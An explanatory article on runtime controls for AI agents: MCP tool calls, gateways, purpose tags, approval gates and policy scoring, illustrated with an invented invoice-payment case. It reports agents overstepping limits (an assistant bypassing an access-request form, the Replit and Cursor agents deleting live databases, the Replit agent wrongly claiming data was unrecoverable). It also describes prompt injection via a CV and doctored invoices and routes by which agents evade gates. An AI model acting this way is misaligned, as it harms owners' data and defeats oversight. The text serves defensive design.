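# Purpose tags, human approval and policy conflict detection as runtime controls on AI agents

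## What an AI agent's action is, and the three ways to check it

Purpose tags, human approval and policy conflict detection are three ways for an organisation to check an AI agent's action before the agent carries it out. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions to complete a task, such as paying an invoice or correcting a customer's record. The checks are runtime controls, which means they apply to the actions an agent proposes while it is working. A purpose tag is a machine-readable label for the business purpose an action serves. An approval gate suspends an action until an authorised person approves or rejects it. Conflict detection finds cases where the organisation's own rules contradict each other about an action, and part of this work can happen before any agent runs.

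These names are descriptive, and the field has no settled ones. Practitioners also use "purpose-based access control" or "intent-based permissions" for purpose tags, "human-in-the-loop approval" for human approval, and "policy analysis" for policy conflict detection. The abbreviations clash too. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) use PBAC for "policy-based" access control and warn that other papers use it for "purpose-based".

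### Agents and tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. It can suggest a list of steps, but a person has to open the calendar, create the ticket and send the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An agent takes those steps itself. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) lists an agent's usual parts: a model that decides what to do next, a set of tools (database queries, web requests, email), some form of memory, and often a few checks that the developer built in.

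Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent with the task "prepare a quarterly report". It may read customer records, query a financial database, fetch competitors' data from the web, draw charts and email the result. The model isn't given this sequence in advance. It chooses each step based on what the earlier steps returned, and it may take a different route on another run. Kaptein and colleagues have seen tasks take from a handful of steps to thousands. A company therefore has to check an agent's actions as they happen, whereas it can review a conventional payment program once and know what it will do.

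Each of those actions is a tool call, a structured request from the agent to an outside system. A widely used format is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with other software. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act on the world.

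Under MCP, a server (here, a program that stands in front of the payment system) publishes a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema of the parameters the tool expects. The model reads the list and selects a tool, and the software around the model, called the client, sends the request. This invented call follows the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification of July 2026:

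```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier_id": "SUP-2041",
      "invoice_id": "INV-7718",
      "amount": 18400,
      "currency": "USD",
      "bank_account": "ACCT-5530"
    }
  }
}
```

The first two fields give the version of the message format and a number that lets the client match the reply to the request. `method` marks the message as a tool call, `name` identifies the tool, and `arguments` holds the tool's inputs. A real request also carries metadata about the protocol version and the client. The server runs the tool and sends back a result, which the model reads before it chooses its next step.

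Here the model chose the tool and supplied the arguments, including the account number. The MCP specification calls tools "model-controlled" for this reason. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it does not require applications to ask anyone for approval or specify how they should ask.

Surapani and colleagues define a tool invocation as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or act on information. This includes payments, which are the obvious thing to check, but also lookups in a supplier database, some of which expose data that the person who set the task has no right to see.

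### Why valid credentials do not make an action right

The payment system requires credentials before it pays anyone, usually a key or token that shows who is calling and which functions that caller may use. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes identity, from authorization, which determines whether a particular action is permissible. People often confuse the two. A token with the common permission `email.send` lets its holder send email, but it does not record which task the email belongs to or who may receive it. Similarly, a payment token that permits the $18,400 call above would also permit the same call with a different account number.

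Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, identify the missing check as whether the user's request justifies the call. In their example, an organisation lets an agent read records and export them in bulk, because some of its jobs need exports. A user then asks it to show this period's records and summarise any anomalies. If the agent proposes a bulk export, the call passes the credential check even though the request didn't call for an export. The permissions cover everything the agent may ever do, and the request needs only a small part of that.

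In practice the gap is often large. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, says that agent frameworks commonly acquire broad credentials that last indefinitely and require no authorization for each action. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that an agent which has logged in to an MCP server gains access to every tool the server exposes. The July 2026 specification allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, but does not require it to. Even a shorter list would not help with the payment, because an accounts-payable agent needs the payment tool.

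The harder problem in *AI Identity* is that a tool call includes no verifiable reference to the consent or policy evaluation that justified it. The five arguments in the example call describe a payment completely, but none records who wanted it or why.

An agent can overstep its authority even when no one is attacking it. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an office assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, without being told to, the agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly. The failure is an ordinary one, in which the agent pursued the user's goal by means the user had no authority to use. This is a single anecdote, so it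 doesn't show how often such failures happen.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Attackers can cause the same kind of failure on purpose. Prompt injection is text in a document, message or web page that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives a simple example. A recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs against the job requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model complies.

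Language models have this weakness because they receive the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predict what comes next. They have no internal boundary between commands and the material to be processed. Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, which engineers fixed with queries that keep user input separate from commands so that the database can't execute it. David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a fix of that kind. He advises designers to assume that an attacker could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow.

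An accounts-payable agent reads invoices written by outsiders. If an outsider hides new bank details in white text at the foot of a PDF, the agent could use them as the `bank_account` argument in a payment call. The call would be well formed and the credentials genuine.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone steers into using its permissions on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Staff had also given the compiler permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company's billing file was stored. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the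 debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler's having authority from two sources, not to its code, which had been correct when its programmers wrote it. The compiler "serves two masters", and it could not indicate which authority it was using for which file. He proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the debugging file, because a file name alone would not have been enough.

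With agents, the term "confused deputy" covers two situations. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the first as an agent acting on a resource that the agent is permitted to access but the user is not. For example, an employee who may not open the HR database asks the agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, fetches the figures. In the second situation, the user has done nothing wrong, but an outsider uses text to exploit the user's authority, as with the doctored invoice. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a confused-deputy attack of this second kind. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because a designer can repair a compiler but cannot make a model reliably tell apart the parties whose authority it acts on. He concludes that protection should rest mainly on safeguards outside the model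 that limit what the system can do. An instruction in the agent's prompt is no substitute for these safeguards, since it makes a bad action less likely but cannot block it.

### The decision point and the enforcement point

Surapani and colleagues write that the model proposes an action and the system around it authorizes it. An enforcement point, often a gateway between the agent and the outside system, intercepts the tool call and holds it. It sends the details to a decision point, which evaluates the organisation's policies. A policy is a rule, in machine-readable form or in plain language, that permits an action, forbids it or makes it depend on approval. The decision point returns allow, deny or ask for approval, and the enforcement point then forwards the call, refuses it or keeps it on hold.

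This arrangement comes from ordinary access control and is some twenty years older than today's agents. It is useful here because the agent has no part in the decision, so the decision point can apply the same rules to the same call even if persuasive text has swayed the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included this separation among ten design principles for agent identity on 27 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the agency holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of measures, including minimal privileges and deterministic access decisions. NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles.

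Separation does not settle what the decision point should check. NIST had left this open in February, when Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how an agent might convey the intent of its actions and prove its authority for a specific one. NIST received more than 600 responses. A decision point that checks only credentials will approve the doctored invoice, so it needs other information as well.

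### Three questions about one action

A purpose tag records what a task is for, so the decision point can compare each call with that purpose. If the tag reads "summarise records", a bulk export does not fit, and the decision point can refuse it even though the agent holds the permission. Zhu and Wang's system similarly derives a short-lived certificate from the user's request, which can narrow the agent's standing permissions but never widen them. The check depends on where the tag comes from, because if the agent writes its own, an injected instruction that changes the payment might also change the tag.

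An approval gate requires agreement from a person with the authority to accept the action. That person can notice things no rule anticipated and answers for the decision afterwards. Vuppala points out that if the agent can click its own approve button, the record of approval doesn't show that a person agreed. Kaptein and colleagues worry that approval settles only whether one action is acceptable when the agent proposes it, not whether an earlier step already broke a rule or whether the reviewer has time to read what is on the screen.

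Policy conflict detection checks whether the organization's rules agree about an action. A policy conflict exists when two policies require incompatible outcomes, or when together they make a legitimate task impossible. The agent may have done nothing wrong. Conflicts typically arise because different departments wrote their rules at different times and for different reasons. A clerk who notices a conflict can ask someone about it, but a decision point has to return an answer, so somebody must either remove the conflict in advance or specify how the software should handle it.

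### The invoice example

One invented case will serve for all three controls. A company runs an accounts-payable agent that reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and proposes payments. A supplier's invoice for $18,400 arrives, and the agent proposes the `send_payment` call shown earlier. Its credentials are valid, and paying suppliers is its job. The company has three policies that bear on the call:

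- Rule A: payments over $10,000 need the approval of the budget owner, the manager whose budget bears the cost.
- Rule B: the company pays critical suppliers the same day.
- Rule C: no payment goes to bank details that changed in the last 30 days.

This supplier is on the critical list, and its bank details were changed last week. Neither fact appears in the tool call, so the decision point has to get both from the company's supplier records. Those records show when the details changed, but not whether the supplier or a fraudster asked for the change.

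## Where the check sits and what it can see

Purpose tags, approvals and conflict rules can stop a payment only if something intercepts the payment and holds it while the decision point evaluates it. How well these controls work depends on whether the agent can bypass the check and how much information the decision point has when it evaluates the payment.

In the $18,400 payment example, the `send_payment` call passes from the model through the client to the server, which makes the payment. Until the server acts, any component on the way can drop the call without harm. After the payment, the company can only try to get its money back.

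The company could put Rule A, which requires the budget owner's approval above $10,000, at several points on this route:

- in the agent's prompt, where the model reads it before choosing a call;
- in the agent's own code, so that the client tests the amount before sending the request;
- in a gateway outside the agent's process, between the client and the server.

Unlike a rule in the prompt, a check in the agent's code can block the call, but it runs under the agent's own authority. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent able to write code could in principle use that ability to bypass the check, and that the organisation cannot audit or update the check separately from the agent. A gateway avoids both problems, provided the payment system accepts requests only from the gateway.

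In Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*, Gourab Basu, an engineer at the integration software company meshIQ, gives the example of a $100 limit on refunds. A check on the proposed call can pause a larger refund until a person confirms it.

A company can also review an agent's actions afterward by checking the agent's logs against its policies. This helps auditors and finds violations but can't prevent them. Sometimes it is the only option, for example when another firm runs the agent and supplies only logs.

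### An instruction with nothing behind it

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and by SaaStr's count he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it himself.

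The agent wrote afterwards that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, but a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence. It is clearer that development work and the live app shared one database, which the agent could write to directly. According to SaaStr, Replit's architecture at the time could not enforce a true freeze, so the freeze existed only as text that the model read.

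Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the editor keeps using the development database after the user publishes the app, which protects the live data even if the agent ignores every instruction. SaaStr noted that the planning mode still would not enforce a freeze.

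### How much enforcement adds

*AgentPolicyForge* (October 2026) tests how well a recent model follows a written policy in episodes that tempt it to break the policy. When the prompt left the policy out, the agent carried out forbidden calls in more than 98% of these episodes. With the policy in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 still did so in 14.77% of episodes in one set of domains and 13.16% in another. A separate guard model, trained to judge proposed calls from outside the agent, reduced these rates to 8.22% and 7.89%. It also rejected fewer harmless requests. The comparison is inexact because the guard judged fixed proposals, while the agent could revise its own.

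That guard is itself a trained model and makes mistakes. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used ordinary code instead, working with the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a test in which an agent handles simulated customers' bookings under a written policy. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the policy forbids it. With OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error.

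Each gate is a small function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, and returns allow or reject. It doesn't call a model or change any data. One gate checks whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, and another blocks changes to the number of passengers. After a rejection, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

With four gates in place, gpt-4o-mini's success rate over 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many trials gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. For gpt-5.2 the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. Both models are older than those in use in December 2026.

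Blocking actions helps an agent finish its work because a forbidden change leaves the database in the wrong state, which makes the task a failure. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The gate checks only the booking record, so the customer's claims do not affect its decision. In runs with gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, agents with the gate succeeded 16 times out of 16, and agents without it succeeded at most once in 16.

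The gates differed greatly in quality. The cancellation gate rejected 161 calls, all correctly, and accounted for nearly all of the gain. A baggage gate rejected 42 calls, only two correctly. Because a deterministic gate repeats its errors whenever it gets the same input, somebody has to audit each gate. A correct block also doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the task. In one case, the agent kept making calls that the gate rejected and failed all five trials. On retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden requests, gates brought no measurable benefit.

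Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand for particular tasks and tested them on those same tasks. *NOMOS* (October 2026) instead compiles written policies into gates. On airline tasks it cut violations about 25-fold, but the agent also made only a third as many changes to bookings, so some of the improvement may come from the agent doing less. On retail tasks the agent made as many changes as before.

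### What a policy can take into account

This kind of gate checks one call at a time against the current database, but many of the violations that organisations worry about involve a sequence of calls. For example, an agent may be allowed to read customer records and to send email, but reading the records and then emailing an outsider could be a data leak.

Kaptein and colleagues, in March 2026, proposed a model that covers such cases. It treats every policy as a function:

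$$\pi_j(A, P, s, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

Here A is the agent, together with whatever the organisation has registered about it, such as its owner and risk class. P is the list of steps the agent has completed in this task, and s is the action it now proposes, including the action's inputs. Σ is shared state, facts that no single agent's history contains, such as which other agents have opened confidential files. The output is the probability that carrying out s would violate policy j. The function must be deterministic, so that an auditor who supplies the same inputs gets the same number.

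The data-leak policy, for example, takes the agent's history into account. It returns 0 unless the proposed action sends data outside the organisation. In that case, it returns the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed so far, divided by the maximum level on the scale. On a four-point scale, an outgoing email scores 0.75 if the most sensitive records the agent has read are level 3, and 0 if it has read nothing sensitive.

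Shared state matters when a breach involves two agents. Suppose a bank separates its advisory work from its trading. An advisory agent opens details of a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so the bank can detect the breach of that separation only by looking at both agents' actions together.

Ordinary access control fits the same form, with most of the inputs missing:

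$$\pi_{\text{access}}(A, P, s, \Sigma) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the type of } s \text{ is in Allowed}(A) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Only the agent's identity and the type of action affect the result. If the accounts-payable agent may use `send_payment`, every payment scores 0, whatever the amount, the destination or the document the agent has just read. Rule A depends on the amount and a record of approval, and Rule C depends on a date from the supplier records, so this kind of access control cannot express either rule. A prompt does not fit the model, because it changes which actions the agent is likely to propose but does not evaluate them.

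Several policies usually apply to one action. Kaptein and colleagues combine their outputs into a single score:

$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

Each factor is the probability that the action respects one policy. The product is meant to be the probability that the action respects them all, and v is meant to be the probability that it violates at least one. If two policies return 0.1 and 0.2, v = 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28. The organisation sets two thresholds on v. The engine allows the action if v is below the lower threshold and blocks it if v is above the higher one. If v is between them, the engine can pause the task and ask a person.

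Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the violations are independent, an assumption that Kaptein and colleagues never state. If the less likely violation occurs only together with the other, the true figure is 0.2. If the two never occur together, it is 0.3. The error is small with two policies, but it grows with the number of policies. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64. If all twenty respond to the same risk, the true probability is 0.05.

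Company rules often overlap. The privacy, security and legal departments may each have a rule about customer data leaving the company, and one email can trigger all three. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would block, and that organisations lack tools for finding such interactions.

The problem disappears for most rules. Kaptein and colleagues expect the large majority to return only 0 or 1, where 1 means a prohibition, and a single 1 makes v equal to 1 however the policies are related.

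Another weakness of graduated scores is that nobody yet has enough labelled records to check their accuracy. A score of 0.7 should mean that 70% of such actions turn out to be violations. All three researchers work with Kyvvu, a company building an engine of this kind, and its engine instead treats scores as measures of severity. This undermines the model's larger aim of getting as much useful work as possible from a company's agents while keeping expected violations within a fixed budget. Such a budget has a clear meaning only if the scores are real probabilities. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

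### The same action in different words

A policy also has to cover an action however the agent performs it. An agent could make the same payment through an MCP call, a web form or a script, and a rule that matches the name `send_payment` would catch only the MCP call. *CAVA* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that translates requests from different sources into one standard record, the canonical action. Its fields include the tool, the operation, the risk category, the systems involved, whether the action is reversible, and the target, such as an account. The system then puts selected fields into a fixed order and computes a hash, a short code that policies and approvals use to refer to the action.

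Wang's main example is `git push origin main`, a command that publishes a programmer's code. Adding an option, or running the command inside another command shell, changes the text but not the effect. Conversely, a documentation search for "git push" contains the text but publishes nothing.

Wang's June 2026 benchmark has 96 scenarios, expanded into 384 variants across command shells, MCP-style tools, browsers and hosted agents. CAVA scored a perfect 1.0 on all nine measures. Two other rules, one comparing raw text and one checking the first word of a command, each scored 0 on recognising rewritten actions and 0.5 on leaving harmless commands alone.

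These results show that the translation works on known cases, and Wang claims little more than that. The competing rules were very simple, and some measures rest on few examples, with 12 variants for recognising rewritten actions and 8 pairs for keeping different actions apart. Wang's company, Ond Holdings, has a commercial interest in the result and withheld the parsers it uses in production.

The choice of fields also determines which actions count as the same. The published list includes the target account but not the amount, so payments of $18,400 and $184,000 to the same account would share a fingerprint unless the designers put the amount in the record's general metadata and included that metadata in the hash. This matters especially when an approval has to cover one exact action.

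### Four placements compared

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, an open specification from February (Errico, 2026), compares four places for the check: the gateway, a software library (SDK) inside the agent's program, a monitor in the operating system's kernel, and a vendor's hook. The kernel monitor can watch the agent open files, start programs and connect to other machines. A vendor can offer the hook when a company rents an agent that runs on the vendor's systems, and the hook consults the customer's policy service before each tool call. The specification also rates resistance to bypass, but these ratings are Errico's design judgements and are not based on measurements.

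| Placement | What the company must control | Resistance to bypass | What the check can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The network | High | Tools, inputs and earlier calls | Calls outside the protocol; the user's request, unless the client passes it on |
| Library in the agent | The agent's code | Medium | The user's request, conversation and memory | Calls through code that bypasses the library |
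| Kernel monitor | The host machine | Very high | Files, connections and programs | The business meaning of an action; encrypted content |
| Vendor hook | Only the policy | Depends on the vendor | What the vendor exposes | What the vendor leaves out |

The placement that is hardest to bypass gives the check the least information about the action. In the invoice example, a kernel monitor would detect an encrypted connection to the payment server but could not distinguish a payment from a balance enquiry. A library could read the invoice and the user's request, but it runs inside the program it is supposed to control. A gateway receives the five arguments of the call and can look up the supplier, which is enough to apply Rules A and C. To check whether the payment fits the task, it also needs the user's original request, which Errico recommends passing to it when the session starts.

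Errico argues that a kernel monitor alone cannot satisfy the specification and suggests using one as a backstop behind a gateway or library. *AgentBouncer* (November 2026) tries to supply the context a kernel monitor lacks. It intercepts requests to the operating system before the kernel executes them and has a language model judge unfamiliar ones using the agent's task and current tool call.

The specification also requires that a denied action have no effect and that the system have no "fail-open" mode, in which calls go through unchecked when the check breaks down. Reddy and colleagues' gates would not meet the second requirement, because their software lets a call proceed if a gate crashes. That is reasonable in a benchmark, where it avoids false blocks, but in a payment system it would let calls bypass the rule whenever a gate crashed. Errico is not entirely consistent here, since the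 description of the library placement lists failing open as a possible setting. Failing closed also has a drawback, because an outage of the decision point stops every agent that depends on it.

### Routes that avoid the check

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the production database of the company PocketOS while working on a task in a test environment. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* lists the model as reportedly Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on the hosting service Railway. According to Railway's version of events, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to call Railway's deletion function directly. The token covered everything in the account.

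Railway already gave anyone who deleted data through its dashboard 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the programming interface instead, where deletion was immediate. Railway recovered the data, and on 1 May it announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions through that interface (Railway, 2026).

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) states that a gate protects a deployment only when every path to an outside effect passes through it. This is hard to guarantee when agents can run code, because a program may reach a system without using the tool that the gateway monitors. The gateway may also record a whole script as one action and miss what happens inside it. Kaptein and colleagues list this as an open problem and advise companies to limit code execution in high-risk uses or confine it to a controlled environment. Gourab Basu adds that some agent frameworks have no reliable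 way to intercept a call before it runs.

Test results can hide this weakness. *ActPlane* (June 2026) found that existing benchmarks tested enforcement at the tool call, but not whether it held when an agent caused an effect indirectly. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, for instance, the airline agents could change a booking only through tools that the gates could intercept. A company has to create that condition itself. For the accounts-payable agent, this means keeping the payment credential in the gateway, out of the agent's reach, so that the payment system refuses a request sent by any other route.

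## How an action gets a purpose tag and how rules use it

Even when every payment has to pass through a gateway, the decision point needs more than credentials to assess a payment, and a purpose tag can supply the extra information. The idea of tying an action to a purpose predates AI agents and comes from data protection law, which restricts what organisations may do with personal details they already hold.

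### Purpose limitation in law and in databases

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lets organisations collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this purpose limitation. The regulation covers personal data, so a company that also tags its supplier payments with purposes is applying the idea outside the regulation's scope.

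Ordinary access control can't apply such a rule, because it records who may read a table but not why they are reading it. *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed a database that stores purposes with every record and requires a purpose with every query. In its example, Alice lets an online bookseller use her data only for her purchase, while Bob also agrees to registration and recommendations. Before running a query, the database checks that the employee may query for the stated purpose and that the purpose covers every column in the query. It then returns only the records whose purposes include the query's, so a query tagged "recommendations" finds Bob's books but not Alice's.

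These two checks don't stop Mallory, a dishonest employee in customer service, who tags a query "purchase" and asks for every customer's email address. Customer service needs email addresses to answer questions about orders, so the tag is valid. Agrawal and colleagues added a third check on the results, which compares the query with the usual pattern for that employee and purpose. If customer service normally reads fewer than 1,000 records a day, Mallory's query is unusual.

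An agent can do much the same thing without dishonesty. In SC Media, Suresh Sridharan of the identity-software company Saviynt describes an agent that has to retrieve one user's sales opportunities but might fetch every user's and then filter them. The purpose is legitimate, but the agent has read far more than it needed, so rules about purpose have to be combined with limits on how much data an agent can read.

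### The purpose tree and the compliance test

Agrawal and colleagues used a flat list of purposes and suggested a hierarchy as a later improvement. Byun and Li developed one in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*. Their purposes form a tree with "general purpose" at the top and admin, purchase, shipping and marketing below it. Marketing divides into direct and third-party marketing, and each of those divides again.

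Every data item has two sets of purposes attached to it: the allowed intended purposes (AIP) and the prohibited intended purposes (PIP). A query comes with an access purpose (AP). The test is:

$$IP^* = AIP^{\downarrow} - PIP^{\updownarrow}, \qquad \text{AP complies if and only if } AP \in IP^*$$

The down arrow adds every purpose below the listed ones in the tree, and the double arrow adds every purpose below or above them. Permitting a purpose therefore also permits those below it, while prohibiting a purpose also prohibits those below and above it. If a purpose is both permitted and prohibited, the prohibition applies.

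Suppose a customer allows "general purpose" and prohibits "third-party marketing". Queries for admin or direct marketing comply, but a query for third-party email does not. A query for plain "marketing" also fails because marketing includes the third-party kind, so anyone who wants the data for direct marketing must specify that purpose.

The upward spread is easy to get wrong. If a company prohibits the purpose at the top of the tree for an item, no query for that item can comply. Even a worked example in Byun and Li's manuscript contains a mistake. It allows admin and direct marketing and prohibits direct email, but the printed answer leaves out direct marketing by phone, which the formula permits.

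The law leaves to judgement whether a new use is "incompatible" with the original purpose, and the answer can be arguable. Whoever draws the tree and labels the data also has to decide this in advance, and the software then applies that decision to every query.

### Where an agent's tag comes from

The test is only as reliable as the access purpose it receives. Byun and Li considered having the user state the purpose, having the company register it for each application, or having the system infer it from the context. They chose the first option, in which users add a few words to the query (`SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing`) and the system verifies that the user's role permits that purpose. For AI agents, the tag can come from the agent's registration, the user's request or the agent itself.

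**The registered purpose** is the one the company records when it deploys the agent. Kaptein and colleagues keep it in the agent's record, alongside its tools and a hash of its definition. The policy engine recomputes the hash when a task starts, so the company must register the agent again if its prompt changes or it gains a tool. The registered purpose can show what the company deployed the agent to do, and no invoice can alter it, but it can't show what an individual call is for. The accounts-payable agent makes all its payments, including any mistaken or fraudulent ones, under the same registered purpose.

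One of Kaptein and colleagues' example policies reports a violation if this record lacks a purpose, risk class or owner. The engine evaluates the policy once, at deployment. This keeps undocumented agents out, but a purpose as vague as "business operations" would pass, and the policy never compares the purpose with the agent's actions.

Organisations might also be tempted to set purposes too broadly, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI the ICO's early thoughts on the data protection implications* (2026). The article discusses a January 2026 report on agentic AI by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). SCL's *ICO issues report on agentic AI* connects overly broad purposes to open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents, whose owners can't say in advance what the agents will need to do.

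**A purpose derived from the user's request** is more specific. In Zhu and Wang's system, the gateway reads only the authenticated user's message, not attachments, web pages, tool results or the model's earlier replies. It uses the message to produce a certificate that lists the permitted classes of action (read, summarise, create, export and so on), the records they may touch, limits on their effect, and an expiry time. The certificate also includes a hash of the request and is valid only for the same user and application. If the user asks for a new entry with the amount 23.50, a call with 2350 fails the check.

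A request with several steps gets several certificates. When a user asks the agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete the one the user picks, the first certificate covers only reading and summarising. The gateway issues the deletion certificate after the user chooses a record.

This kind of tag can link a call to a known person's request, but someone or something has to interpret that request. In a June 2026 study, Zhu and Wang tested three open-weight models on 55 invented requests each. The models identified the broad class of action correctly for 73% (Llama-3.3-70B) to 85% (GPT-OSS-120B) of requests. They identified the exact records correctly for only 18% (Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B) to 58% (GPT-OSS-120B).

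The full system had the same weakness. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the gateway accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the request, 24 of them with an inflated amount. None of the 40 took effect, because the system held them as drafts for review. None of the 108 trials with harmless requests finished without review either, and only 36 got as far as a usable draft. All three models are older than those in use in December 2026, and newer ones may well extract limits better.

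*Beyond OAuth* (2026) goes further and treats the user's task as the authorization. Its example is "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". A fixed permission can't express that amount because it depends on the balance at the time. The authorization covers this transfer and ends when the transfer is done. This works when the task is precise, but Surapani and colleagues point out that many requests, such as "triage these tickets", give a goal without specifying the permitted operations, recipients or time limits.

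An agent that starts work when an email arrives may have no user request. For the accounts-payable agent, the only new text is the invoice, which an outside supplier wrote. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes information that may influence a decision from a source with the authority to approve something. On that view, the invoice can supply the amount but not the purpose. The company would have to derive the purpose from an employee's standing instruction, such as "pay invoices that match an order", which is little more specific than the registered purpose.

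**The declared purpose** is the one the agent states for each call. It can be the most precise of the three, because the agent has just chosen the step and can name the invoice it belongs to. It also allows rules that depend on the task. Help Net Security's *Securing agentic AI with intent-based permissions* gives the example of an agent that may read a customer's personal details to resolve a support ticket but not to train a model. But a declaration shows only what the agent stated, and an injected instruction can change that too.

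For human users, Byun and Li checked the stated purpose against the user's role. A company can do something similar with agents by having the decision point accept a declared purpose only if it is at or below the registered purpose in the tree. If a user made a request, the declared purpose must also be at or below the purpose derived from that request. The agent can then choose among the purposes people have given it, but it can't add one.

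### AgentCap's intent check and token

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system from November 2026 that puts declared purposes into practice. AgentCap calls them intents. For each tool the company writes a grant, which sets the terms on which an agent may use it. This invented grant for the invoice example follows AgentCap's policy language and takes its numbers from the paper's banking policy:

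```
grant send_payment {
  action: write
  resource: "payments/suppliers"
  intent: [settle_matched_invoice]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [read_invoice, match_order]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  deny_groups: [financial_write]
  bound_params: [bank_account]
}
```

The agent proposes a call and declares an intent. A policy engine outside the agent then checks seven conditions, and a single failure is enough for a refusal:

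- AgentCap has not sandboxed the agent, which it does after repeated suspicious behaviour.
- The company's catalogue contains the tool.
- Protected arguments, here `bank_account`, do not come solely from untrusted text.
- The declared intent is on the grant's list.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds valid tokens for the steps that must come first, here reading the invoice and matching it to an order.
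- The new permission would not complete a combination that the policy forbids, such as two kinds of financial authority in one session.

If all seven hold, the engine issues a token, a small signed record that names the agent, session, action, resource and declared intent, and gives an expiry time and the number of calls it covers. Under the grant above, the token covers one payment within 30 seconds. A separate gateway passes the call to the payment system only after it verifies the signature and checks that the token has not expired or been revoked, that it has calls left, and that the agent, action and resource match. Issuing a token took a median of 67 microseconds and verifying one took 80, so tokens add little delay.

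A refusal also lowers the agent's trust score, which affects later calls. The score starts at 0.8 by default, and each anomaly, including a refusal, multiplies it by 0.7. One refusal takes it to 0.56, which is too low for the payment grant. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so by these formulas the agent would need 79 normal outcomes in a row before it could make another payment. An honest agent that picks the wrong intent once would be unable to make payments for some time, unless the company chose a gentler setting.

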